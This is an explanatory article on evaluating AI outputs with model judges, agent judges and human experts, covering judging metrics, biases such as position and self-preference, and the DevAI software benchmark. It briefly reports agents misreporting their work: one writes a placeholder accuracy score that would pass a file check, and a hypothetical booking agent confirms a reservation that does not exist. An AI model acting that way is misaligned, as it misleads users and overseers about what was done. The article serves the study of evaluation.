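# LLM-as-a-Judge, Agent-as-a-Judge and Human-as-a-Judge: three ways to evaluate AI outputs

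## The three kinds of judge and how judges are tested

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write summaries, medical advice and computer programs. AI agents, which are language models that operate software step by step, book flights and repair code. A short program can sometimes check how good these outputs are. When it can't, developers use three kinds of judge. An LLM judge (LLM-as-a-Judge) is a language model that reads a fixed set of material and returns a verdict. An agent judge (Agent-as-a-Judge) is an AI system that carries out its own checks, such as opening files, running code or searching the web, and bases its verdict on the results. A human judge (Human-as-a-Judge) is a person, normally with relevant skill, who evaluates the output alone or on a panel. Zhuge and colleagues compared all three in a 2024 experiment on AI-built software.

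### Outputs that need a judge

Many outputs can be checked without a judge. An exact-match scorer compares an answer with the one correct string. A unit test runs code and checks the result. A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, recommends exact match for questions such as a firm's revenue in a given quarter. For code, the guide describes SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from bug reports on popular Python projects. A repair passes if the failing tests now succeed and no other test breaks. These checks are fast, cheap and easy to reproduce.

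Tests also reject good work that their writers did not foresee. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5, given a flight-booking problem, found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result than the expected solution. The test marked this as a failure. For much output, nobody can write a test at all. For example, whether a market survey is comprehensive depends on what the reader wants it for, and even then experts may disagree. A model can grade free-form work like this, but its verdicts vary between runs and need calibration against human judges, who are slow and expensive.

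### Reading and checking

You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, give formal definitions of the two automated judges. The LLM judge is a function:

ŷ = J(x, C)

Here x is the output being evaluated, C is the context supplied with it, and ŷ is the verdict, which may be a score, a preference between two outputs or a written critique. C can include a rubric (a written list of criteria), a reference answer, worked examples, or part of a trajectory (the record of the steps an agent took). C is fixed before the judge starts, and the judge cannot add to it.

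The agent judge is a loop:

aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ),  oₜ = Ω(aₜ),  sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ),  ŷ = g(s_T)

The starting state s₀ holds the output and its context. At each step, the judge's policy π selects an action a, such as opening a file. The action returns an observation o, and the update u adds it to the state. When checking ends at step T, the function g turns the state into a verdict.

An agent may end a conversation by telling the customer that it has booked a flight. Anthropic uses this example to distinguish the transcript from the outcome, which is whether a reservation exists in the database. An LLM judge with only the transcript sees a polite exchange and a confirmation. An agent judge could query the database, find no reservation, record that in its state, check a neighbouring date in case the agent mistyped it, and return "fail". If the only question were whether the reservation exists,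 a state check (a fixed test of what the task left behind) would be enough, and no judge would be needed. An agent judge becomes useful when the question is more open-ended, such as whether this customer would accept the booking.

People use the word "agent" loosely, so You and colleagues define what counts as Agent-as-a-Judge. At least one explicit operation must obtain evidence, test a particular claim or constraint, or reassess a judgment in light of another check's findings, and the result must feed into the verdict. New role names, extra model calls and planned checks that nobody carries out are not enough. For example, ten models that each score the same essay and then vote are still ten LLM judges, even if one is prompted to act as a critic and another as a scientist. A judge that runs the same test suite before every verdict does qualify, although its procedure never varies. A theorem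 prover alone does not qualify, but a model that calls the prover and uses the answer can.

Debates between models are hard to classify. Yu (2025), in *When AIs Judge AIs*, treats debates and committees of models as part of the same development as agent judges. You et al. count a debate as agent judging when one evaluator reads another's objections and reconsiders. The debaters may still see only the text in front of them, so the same label can cover both a panel that discusses an answer and a judge that runs the code, even though their access to the facts is very different.

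Agent judges also differ in how much they decide for themselves. Some follow checks that a designer fixed in advance. Others read the task first and plan checks to suit it. For example, DREAM, which evaluates AI-written research reports, turns each query into fact checks specific to that report before it starts checking. A third group changes its next steps based on what it finds. *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a judge that enters a simulated world as a character and probes the character under test. The judge ends the episode once it has relevant evidence about that character and a consistent verdict; otherwise the episode runs until time is up. One system can combine these approaches, and even a simple fixed rule belongs to the third group if a finding triggers a further check.

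The January 2026 version of the survey by You and colleagues ranked agent judges from procedural through reactive to self-evolving. The highest level was for systems that refine their own rubrics as they work. The later version groups judges by how they control their checks, and a single judge can now fall under more than one heading.

### Skill, evidence and the number of judges

An agent judge may do better than an LLM judge because its underlying model is more skilled, because it had access to evidence that the LLM judge lacked, or because more models took part. Several of these may change at once, so the most informative experiments change only one.

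Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, kept the judge, its prompt and the scoring constant and varied the material they gave the judge. One example comes from a collection of answers that AI assistants wrote from retrieved passages, in which human annotators had marked the errors. One user wanted to know what homeowners typically pay to add another story, and the assistant replied that the passages did not give this information. A judge given only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs, which is understandable because the reply is fluent and declining to guess is often right. When the same judge also had the passages, it flagged the reply because one passage gave a range of 100 to 300 dollars per square foot.

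A better model does not make up for missing source material. Kumar and colleagues tested three judges on another collection, with the most expensive priced at 10 to 17 times the cheapest. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bad items a judge flags and the share of good items it leaves unflagged. Guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source material and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it, so even the lowest score with the source was far above the highest score without it. In a further test, a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source found 98% as many errors as it did with the whole source.

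The evidence for judging an AI agent can be in what the agent did or in what it left behind. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, gave the same model either the record of the agent's actions (the trajectory), tools for inspecting the files and data after the agent had finished, or both. In two of their three environments, the trajectory judge caught 53% of confirmed harms. Flagging an episode whenever either single-source judge reported harm raised the figure to 94%. A single judge with both sources missed more harms than the judge with only the tools. It also made fewer tool calls, averaging 12.6 per task over 150 computer tasks, against 24.1 for the tools-only judge.

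A judge with access to evidence may still fail to collect it or use it well. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous agents, gave a judge complete server logs in addition to the transcript. The judge missed the same 12 safety violations as it had with the transcript alone, overlooked one more robustness problem and raised two more false alarms. Longer reasoning does not always help. In *AJ-Bench* (2026), a test of agent judges, DeepSeek V3.2 did worse with its thinking mode than without it. Agentic judges may also have no advantage when there is little evidence to collect. You et al. compared scores on three benchmarks of ready-made answer pairs, and most of the agentic judges scored lower than the best models that only reasoned about the text.

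The number of judges is a separate matter again. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put nine models from seven developers on a panel and had them decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. A majority vote improves on its members when they make different mistakes, and a standard formula estimates how many independent votes a panel of k judges is worth, where φ is the average correlation between their errors:

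n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The panel's nine judges had a correlation of 0.391, which made them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. The panel got 72.0% of items right, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% in a simulation with independent judges. On a second dataset, the best member beat the panel, 84.2% to 77.7%. A second verdict added much more when Setia and colleagues combined two judges, probably because those judges read different evidence, while all nine judges on the panel read the same sentences.

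### Scoring a judge against a reference label

Researchers test a judge by comparing its verdicts with reference labels, which are the verdicts they treat as correct. Suppose 80 of 100 outputs deserve "fail" and 20 deserve "pass". One judge fails every output without reading it. Another reads the outputs and gets 14 of the 20 passes and 74 of the 80 fails right.

| | Judge that fails everything | Judge that reads the outputs |
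|---|---|---|
| Deserved passes it passes | 0 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Deserved fails it fails | 80 of 80 | 74 of 80 |
| Agreement rate | 80% | 88% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.625 |
| F1 score for "pass" | 0 | 0.70 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.81 |

The agreement rate is the share of items on which judge and label coincide. By that measure the two judges look similar, because "fail" is so common that a judge can be right most of the time without looking. Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that chance would produce. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, give the formula:

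κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, if the judge's verdicts were unrelated to the labels but each kept its own mix of passes and fails. The judge that reads the outputs passes 20 of them (14 correctly and 6 incorrectly) and fails 80. By chance, its verdict and the label would both be a pass 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time and both be a fail 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, so pₑ is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.88 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.625, where a perfect judge would score 1. For the judge that fails everything, observed and expected agreement are both 0.80, so kappa is 0.

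The F1 score is computed for one class of verdict, here "pass". It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the judge's passes that were deserved) and recall (the share of deserved passes that the judge found). Both are 14 out of 20, so F1 is 0.70. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) object in *Balanced Accuracy* that F1 does not count correct verdicts on the other class and changes when the tester swaps the classes. Their objection holds in the example, where the judge that never reads anything has an F1 score of 0.89 if the score is computed for "fail" instead of "pass".

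Collot and colleagues prefer balanced accuracy, especially for comparing systems with a judge. The judge in the example passes 70% of good outputs and 7.5% of bad ones. If 20% of a system's outputs are good, the judge passes exactly 20%, because its 6 wrong passes per 100 outputs offset its 6 wrong fails. If 50% are good, it passes only 38.75%. A true gap of 30 percentage points between the two systems therefore shrinks to 18.75, even though the judge's error rates are the same for both.

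Kappa can also mislead when one label dominates. If only 2 of the 100 outputs deserved to pass, and a judge correctly judged one of them and 97 of the other 98, agreement would be 98% but kappa only 0.49. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside the corrected figures because nearly every label in a safety test can be the same.

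Two figures for the same judge may also be based on different items. Norman and colleagues tested 21 models on MT-Bench, a set of chat answers that people had compared in pairs, and found that agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points. One judge with 85% agreement had a kappa of about 0.48. Chance correction alone can hardly explain a gap that large, because with two equally common labels, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70. Their agreement rate leaves out pairs that people called a tie, which probably explains much of the remaining gap.

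### Consistent verdicts and correct ones

Reliability is how consistently a judge repeats its verdicts, or how consistently different judges agree. Validity is how well a verdict measures what it is meant to measure. A judge that gives the same wrong verdict every time is reliable but not valid. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) takes the distinction from the social sciences, where random error reduces reliability and systematic error reduces validity.

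Norman and colleagues found that a judge can be consistent and still biased. They had models judge the same pairs of answers several times, in both orders. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored above 0.95 for agreement with themselves, yet both favored answers in a particular position. Qwen chose the same position about 69% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from a judge without position bias. A consistency test is still a sensible place to start because it needs no human labels. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) recommends checking that a judge's results stay stable when the wording of its prompt changes before comparing it with people.

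A judge can give consistent verdicts and still miss changes that should alter them, so consistency alone does not establish validity. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking judges whether scientific claims went further than their evidence, then editing the claims. Some edits changed only the style and should have left the verdict alone. Others changed the claim itself, as when an improvement "in this basin" became one "in all basins", and human annotators confirmed which way the correct verdict should move. At one setting, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the style edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. The test covers a single, rather subtle question, so the second figure should not be read as a general rate at which judges notice meaningful changes.

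Sometimes a judge errs because it was asked the wrong question. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study of AI agents working together. The study was meant to count falsehoods that agents asserted, but its judge looked for any statement incompatible with the facts, so it also counted agents' reports of their teammates' errors. Three capable judges reproduced the problem under the same scoring, which suggests that a stronger model would not have fixed it.

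### Why people usually supply the reference

Most tests of judges use human labels as the reference. Anthropic lists "gold standard quality" among the strengths of human graders and uses them to calibrate model graders. This makes sense for open-ended work, because the quality of an explanation or summary depends largely on how well it serves its readers. But using human labels assumes that the people understood the criterion as the researcher intended, could assess the output, and agreed enough for one label to represent them all. When competent people disagree, comparing a judge's verdicts with theirs becomes a separate statistical problem.

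Chehbouni and colleagues doubt that the first assumption often holds. Human evaluations of machine-written text have used vague instructions and inconsistent definitions for decades, and studies of LLM judges have added more inconsistencies. In SummEval, a widely used set of human ratings of summaries, people rated five summaries side by side on a scale of 1 to 5. Later studies compared LLM judges with those ratings but had the models score summaries one at a time or in pairs, on scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100. One study didn't define fluency for its judge. These differences make a correlation between the human and LLM scores hard to interpret, whether it is high or low.

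The second assumption weakens as outputs get longer and more complex. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) warns that annotators may struggle with such work so much that their labels are no longer a reliable reference. Where the task allows it, a program can supply the label instead. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) does this for agents that call software tools, where correctness means choosing the right tools, giving them the right arguments and calling them in a workable order.

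Another approach is to use a model to extend a small set of human scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a code-quality benchmark of 54 directories. Senior engineers scored 15 of them and settled their disagreements by consensus. The researchers tuned a strong model until its scores came within 0.3 of the engineers' on average, then used it to label the other 39. They acknowledge that on most of the benchmark, a judge's result therefore measures its agreement with another model.

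## Chat answers judged by one model and by voters

In early 2023, the standard tests of language models, exams and short problems with checkable answers, could barely distinguish a chatbot that people liked from the raw model it was built on. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, judge chat answers, and they collected thousands of human votes to compare with its verdicts. Other groups had tried model judges, but nobody had studied them systematically. Researchers still use the study's questions, votes and prompts.

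The votes came from two sources, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena. MT-Bench is a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, divided equally among eight categories such as writing, math and roleplay. For example, a model writes a travel post about Hawaii and must then rewrite it with every sentence starting with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, and 58 people compared the answers in pairs. Most were graduate students, and they earned $20 for judging 20 questions. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type whatever they like, read answers from two unnamed models and vote. The site reveals the models' names only after they vote. It collected about 30,000 votes in its first month from unpaid visitors who didn't have to register.

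### One judgment, step by step

In pairwise judging, GPT-4 receives a question and two answers, labeled A and B. Its instructions are to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. GPT-4 writes a short explanation and then gives a verdict of A, B or a tie. In a second call, it judges the same answers in the opposite order. An answer wins only if GPT-4 picks it both times, and differing verdicts count as a tie.

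The second call matters because the verdict can depend on the order of the answers. On a question about business etiquette in Japan, GPT-4 chose whichever answer came first. Both times, its explanation was that the first answer was more detailed and covered a wider range of topics.

In single-answer grading, the judge scores one answer at a time from 1 to 10. With many models to compare, this takes far fewer calls than pairwise judging. Six models form 15 pairs, so judging each pair in both orders takes 30 calls per question, while single-answer grading takes six. However, two answers of slightly different quality often get the same score.

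The prompt can also include a reference answer, which helps with judging math. In one problem, a customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. One assistant answered $115 and the other $295. As a judge, GPT-4 worked out the correct subtotals of $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 and declared the second assistant right. Asked the question on its own, it gave the correct total of $280. Zheng and colleagues tested ten math questions with the answers in both orders, and GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 trials. Telling it to solve the problem before judging cut the failures to 6. Having it solve the problem in a separate call and including that solution in the judging prompt as a reference cut them to 3.

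### Agreement between GPT-4 and people

Zheng and colleagues defined agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen judges give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question.

| | Ties included | Ties excluded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person, MT-Bench first answers | 66% | 85% |
| Two people, MT-Bench first answers | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 and a person, MT-Bench follow-ups | 66% | 85% |
| Two people, MT-Bench follow-ups | 67% | 82% |
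| GPT-4 and a Chatbot Arena voter | 64% | 87% |
| Random choice | 33% | 50% |

The right-hand column excludes ties, which removes about a third of the comparisons, and these tend to be the close ones. The study became known for this column, where GPT-4 seems to agree with people more than they agree with each other. Agreement rose from about 70% when the two competing models were evenly matched to nearly 100% when one was far better.

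The comparison also favors GPT-4 for a statistical reason, which Zheng and colleagues point out in an appendix. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of people agrees, a rate of one in three. If GPT-4 votes A, it agrees with two of the three people. A judge that usually sides with the majority will therefore appear to agree with people better than they agree with one another. On first answers with ties excluded, the majority vote matched individual voters 90% of the time, compared with 85% for GPT-4. That 90% is an inflated upper limit, since each person's own vote counts toward the majority.

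When labelers disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its explanation. The labelers called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to switch their vote in 34%. The explanations may have included points the labelers had missed, or they may just have been persuasive.

The agreement rate has barely changed since. Excluding ties, the 21 newer judges that Norman and colleagues tested agreed with voters 79% to 85% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 84.8%, about the same as GPT-4 three years earlier. Models have become much better in that time, so the remaining disagreement probably comes more from differences between voters than from weaknesses in the judges.

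### Position bias

Researchers usually measure position bias by counting how often a verdict flips when the answers swap places. Zheng and colleagues made the test hard by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which produced pairs of very similar quality. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude-v1 on 24%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favored whichever answer was shown first.

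Telling the judge to ignore the order does little. The standard prompt already included that instruction, and a shorter prompt without it lowered GPT-4's consistency only from 65% to 62.5%. Adding three examples of good judgments raised it to 77.5%, but the longer prompt made each call four times as expensive.

Recent measurements seem to conflict. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), Norman and colleagues report that position bias "has almost disappeared" from the LLM judges of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the first answer at a rate 0.4 percentage points away from 50%. GPT-5.4 was off by 8.3 points, but they had switched off its built-in reasoning. Zarei, Chang and colleagues found far more bias in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026). They had four judges compare summaries of news articles without allowing ties, and swapping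 the order flipped between 24% and 53% of verdicts.

Part of the difference comes from the models, since Zarei and colleagues used older or smaller ones such as GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1. The closeness of the answers probably matters too, since their summaries were similar in length and nearly paraphrased each other. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 was consistent on 98.8% of pairs when GPT-3.5 faced the much weaker LLaMA-13B, but on only 67.5% when it faced Claude-v1. Claude Haiku 4.5's first-position share was off by 4.1 points on MT-Bench, but on summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) identified 908 comparisons in which order affected Haiku's choice, and in 794 of them Haiku picked whichever summary came second. A low figure on chat answers is therefore weak evidence that the same judge will be unbiased when the answers are closer.

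The prompt's layout can reverse the bias. Zarei and colleagues placed the source article either before or after the two summaries. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favored the summary next to the article.

The basic remedy for position bias is still to judge each pair in both orders and count a split as a tie. This prevents position from deciding the winner, but it doubles the number of judgments and leaves close pairs undecided. Zarei and colleagues also let the judge call two summaries equal and had it reflect on each criterion before choosing. Together, these changes cut order disagreements by 44% to 65%.

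### Length bias

Zheng and colleagues tested for length bias with 23 answers that contained numbered lists. GPT-4 reworded each list without adding information, and the researchers inserted the reworded copy above the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each rated the padded version higher for 21 of the 23 answers, while GPT-4 did so for 2.

Length bias is harder to isolate in ordinary answers because a longer answer may be better. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separates length bias from a preference for quality by testing judges on padded and truncated answers. A judge that chooses by length alone will pick the longer version every time, while one that chooses by quality should reject the padding and prefer a complete answer to a truncated one. Three of the five judges favored padding, but they also chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. A Claude model leaned slightly against padding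 and chose the complete answer 96% of the time.

Evidence of length bias in the newest models is again mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges. This is a little surprising, because better answers are often longer, so even an unbiased judge might show some correlation. Norman and colleagues warn against generalizing beyond their single prompt and measure. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found length bias in all five of its 2026 LLM judges, which had shown no position bias.

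The most direct remedy is to make the answers the same length before judging. In the study by Zarei and colleagues, the longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons, even though winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. Asking the writing models for a certain length wasn't enough. One model came within 10% of the target on only 7% of first drafts, so the researchers used a program that counted the words and sent each draft back until it fit. The longer summary then won 57% of the time. This works for summaries, but answers to many chat questions have no natural length, and a limit could penalize an answer that needs more space.

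### Self-preference

A judge may also favor its own answers. In 2023, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. GPT-3.5 didn't favor itself. Zheng and colleagues concluded that they had too little data to say whether the bias was real.

One difficulty is that a strong model's answers may deserve to win. Researchers can deal with this by looking only at cases where the judge's own answer was worse. But Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, noticed a further problem. If a model got a question wrong, it probably finds that question hard, so it may also struggle to judge other models' answers to it. They therefore compared two probabilities:

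Δ = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer)

Both wrong answers are compared with the same better answer. If the judge is merely confused, the two probabilities should be similar and Δ close to zero. On one set of chat questions, Llama 3.1 8B picked its own inferior answers 39.1% of the time, but Δ was only 6.8 percentage points. For Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 43.5% and 22.9 points, so a substantial bias remained. On average, confusion accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. Most of the models in these experiments were small or several years old.

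In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. To remove differences in writing style, they had each model choose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, then had all the models score the selections from 1 to 7. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same score, average self-preference was 0.003 points.

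The bias returned when the prompt said who had made a selection. Judges scored a selection about 0.4 points higher when it was labeled as their own than when it was attributed to another language model. All ten judges showed this effect, and it was about the same size whether the label was true or false. Removing authors' names before judging is therefore an easy and sensible precaution. The experiment can't show whether judges favor their own prose when they recognize the style, because the selections contained no prose.

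### Questions with a right answer

Agreement with voters doesn't show that a judge can detect errors. If a voter and the judge both like a fluent but wrong answer, the test counts that as a success. An experiment in the 2023 study shows that a model's style can improve much more than its knowledge. Zheng and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 well-chosen ChatGPT conversations. GPT-4's average rating of its answers rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10, while its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3.

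In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a judge can identify the correct answer in a pair. They took hard questions with known answers in general knowledge, reasoning, math and coding, had GPT-4o answer each one several times, and kept the questions it got right on only some attempts. Each of the 350 pairs contains one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model, so writing style does little to reveal which is correct. The judge sees every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as wrong. A judge that guessed at random each time would score about 25%, and one that always picked the first answer would score zero.

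GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a simple prompt and 56.6% with one that told it to write its own answer first. ChatEval, in which several models debate the verdict, scored 34%. o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored highest at 80.9%. GPT-4o was at a disadvantage because the pairs came from questions on which it was unreliable. When Tan and colleagues built a second set from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, that model's score as a judge fell from 64.3% on the first set to 44.8% on the second.

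Judges are now much better at this. Norman and colleagues reported 96.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 95.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. Their scoring was more lenient than the original, but GPT-4o got only 66.7% under the same rules. Their results also show how little MT-Bench reveals about this skill:

| Judge | MT-Bench, agreement with people | JudgeBench, agreement with the known answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% |
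| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 66.7% |

These four judges agreed with people at almost the same rate, but two of them were wrong about a third of the time on questions of fact and logic. A judge can also do well on such questions but match human preferences less well. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), Kimi-K3 scored as high as 93.5% on JudgeBench but no more than 62.4% on Arena-Expert, a set of human preferences on expert-level questions.

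Tan and colleagues had four models solve the JudgeBench questions as well as judge pairs of answers to them. Overall, the models were about as accurate at judging as at solving, although people often assume judging is easier because the judge only has to recognize the right answer. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% correctly. Math was easier to judge than to solve. Coding was harder to judge than to solve for all four models, with Claude solving 88% of the problems but judging only 64% of the pairs correctly.

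The overall match may be partly due to the prompt's instruction that the judge answer the question itself before comparing. A judge that does this and then picks whichever answer looks like its own will be right about as often as it can solve the problem. The experiment shows that these judges gained little from seeing the candidate answers, but it doesn't show that checking is inherently as hard as solving. For code, running both programs would often show which is correct, but an LLM judge can only read them.

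High scores on JudgeBench also don't guarantee that a model will judge well in practice. On JudgeBench, the judge must choose between two answers, one of which is always right. In practice, it often has a single answer and must decide whether anything is wrong with it. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) had models look for faulty steps in long solutions to hard problems. Claude Opus 4.6, which is nearly perfect on JudgeBench, found only 62.5% of the faulty steps. GPT-5.4 did better, with both precision and recall around 80%.

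An answer can still mislead its judge, as the $295 total misled GPT-4. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 models that can judge answers about images. When an answer came with a plausible explanation, 12 of them were more likely to accept it. The exceptions were Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna.

### The limits of voters

Voters have some of the same weaknesses. Zarei and colleagues cite earlier research in which people also rated longer summaries more highly. Tan and colleagues argue that when a problem is too hard to check in the time available, people may choose the longer or more plausible-sounding answer. Chatbot Arena voters know what they wanted because they wrote the question, but if they asked it because they didn't know the answer, they will find it hard to tell when the reply is wrong.

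Expertise can matter even for judging prose. SummEval, the collection of human ratings of summaries, has scores from three people with a background in summarization research and five crowd workers. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, compared the two groups using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does. On fluency, the crowd's agreement with the experts was −0.39, worse than chance. Unlike the experts, the crowd workers also gave similar scores on all four criteria. Two model judges also agreed poorly with the experts on fluency, at −0.42 and −0.11, but their agreement on the other criteria was between 0.48 and 0.64. The models' fluency result may be partly due to formatting, because the summaries are all in lowercase and the models' instructions penalized formatting problems.

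The person an answer is written for is sometimes its best judge. *MindTailor* (Han, Cho and Bak, 2026) presents a system that writes supportive replies to people who describe emotional struggles online. Three model judges compared its replies with those of other systems, judging each pair three times in each order. Five people with graduate training in psychology also rated the replies, and 50 users rated responses to their own posts. Both human groups preferred the new system overall. The model judges mostly did too, but they differed on by how much. In one comparison with a simply prompted model, GPT-4o-mini chose the new system 70% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose it only 53% of the time.

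## Software projects judged by all three in the DevAI experiment

A software project takes longer to judge than a chat answer because it consists of code, data, charts and logs in several folders, and a file with the right name may be empty. In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) had a language model, an AI agent and a panel of experts judge the same projects. The terms Agent-as-a-Judge and Human-as-a-Judge come from their paper. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, had published a very similar idea in a blog post three weeks before the paper was submitted.

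### Tasks with linked requirements

Zhuge and colleagues built DevAI, a benchmark of 55 small AI development tasks. Most start with a one-paragraph request. In one task, a user wants a program that recognizes emotions in recorded speech. The user specifies the dataset, the type of neural network, and the files where the code and results should go. The task has seven requirements to check, such as whether the program removes background noise, whether its accuracy is saved in a particular text file, and whether people can upload a recording through a local web service.

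DevAI has 365 requirements, and many depend on others. In the speech project, one requirement calls for a chart of the emotions that the program confuses. The chart depends on the audio features, the neural network and the accuracy figure. Zhuge and colleagues therefore calculated one score that counts every requirement separately and another that counts a requirement only if everything it depends on is also met.

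The requirements in DevAI are explicit and allow only yes-or-no verdicts. Vaguer wishes, such as that noise removal should leave the speech intact, are listed separately as 125 optional preferences. The comparison of judges excludes these preferences, so its questions are easier to settle than many in a real code review.

Three open-source coding agents, MetaGPT, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands, attempted every task, which produced 165 projects. Each ran on GPT-4o and had 30 minutes per task. GPT-Pilot saved an average of 273 lines of code per task, OpenHands 97 and MetaGPT 11. MetaGPT often left no code file.

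### Three experts and a consensus

Three of the paper's authors, identified only as 231a, 38bb and cn9o, acted as the human judges. They had the project files, the trajectories and the coding agents' source code. After a short discussion of basic standards, they worked separately with few instructions, because Zhuge and colleagues wanted to see how much people differ under ordinary conditions. This first round took 16.5, 19.5 and 22 hours, or 58 hours in total.

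Afterwards, each expert wrote down the rules they had followed, which differed. Expert 38bb passed code only if it ran and did its job, and supplied a starting point when the project had none. Expert cn9o did not run the code, read each requirement literally and rejected placeholder data, which GPT-Pilot often used. Expert 231a accepted charts and reports that made sense, even if a specialist would find faults in them.

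Pairs of experts disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of the requirements. Some disagreements came from mistakes, since it is easy to miss one error message in a long log. Others came from different readings of an ambiguous requirement.

The three human evaluators then met for 9.5 hours, which adds 28.5 person-hours of work. They showed each other their evidence and agreed on a verdict for every requirement. These verdicts became the reference labels for all the judges.

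| Consensus verdict | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements met, counted separately | 22.13% | 44.80% | 42.89% |
| Requirements met, counting dependencies | 6.55% | 28.96% | 28.68% |
| Tasks completed in full | 0 of 55 | 1 of 55 | 1 of 55 |

A majority vote of the first-round verdicts matched the consensus on 94% to 95% of requirements, so the long discussion changed about 60 of the roughly 1,100 majority verdicts.

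### One requirement through the agent judge

Zhuge and colleagues modeled their agent judge on how the experts had worked. Its best version has five modules: graph, locate, read, retrieve and ask. The requirement that the speech program save its accuracy in `results/metrics/recognition_accuracy.txt` illustrates how they work together.

The graph module maps the project's files, its units of code and the links between them. The locate module shows a language model the folder structure and the requirement, and the model returns up to five relevant file paths. For this requirement, the model should return the accuracy file if there is one. The read module opens the chosen files. It handles 33 formats, including images and video, so it could also inspect the chart of confused emotions.

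If the judge has the trajectory, the retrieve module searches for the most recent steps in which the coding agent ran, loaded or saved those files, and extracts any errors or warnings from them. These might show, for example, that the program crashed before writing its result. Finally, the ask module puts this evidence and the requirement into one prompt. The model outputs "satisfied" or "unsatisfied", with a justification of one or two sentences that cites the evidence.

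A fixed test that checks whether the accuracy file exists wouldn't always be enough. On an object-detection task, OpenHands wrote a script that would save an accuracy score of 0.0, with a comment that the real calculation should replace it. The resulting file would pass the test, but a judge that reads the script can see that the score is a placeholder.

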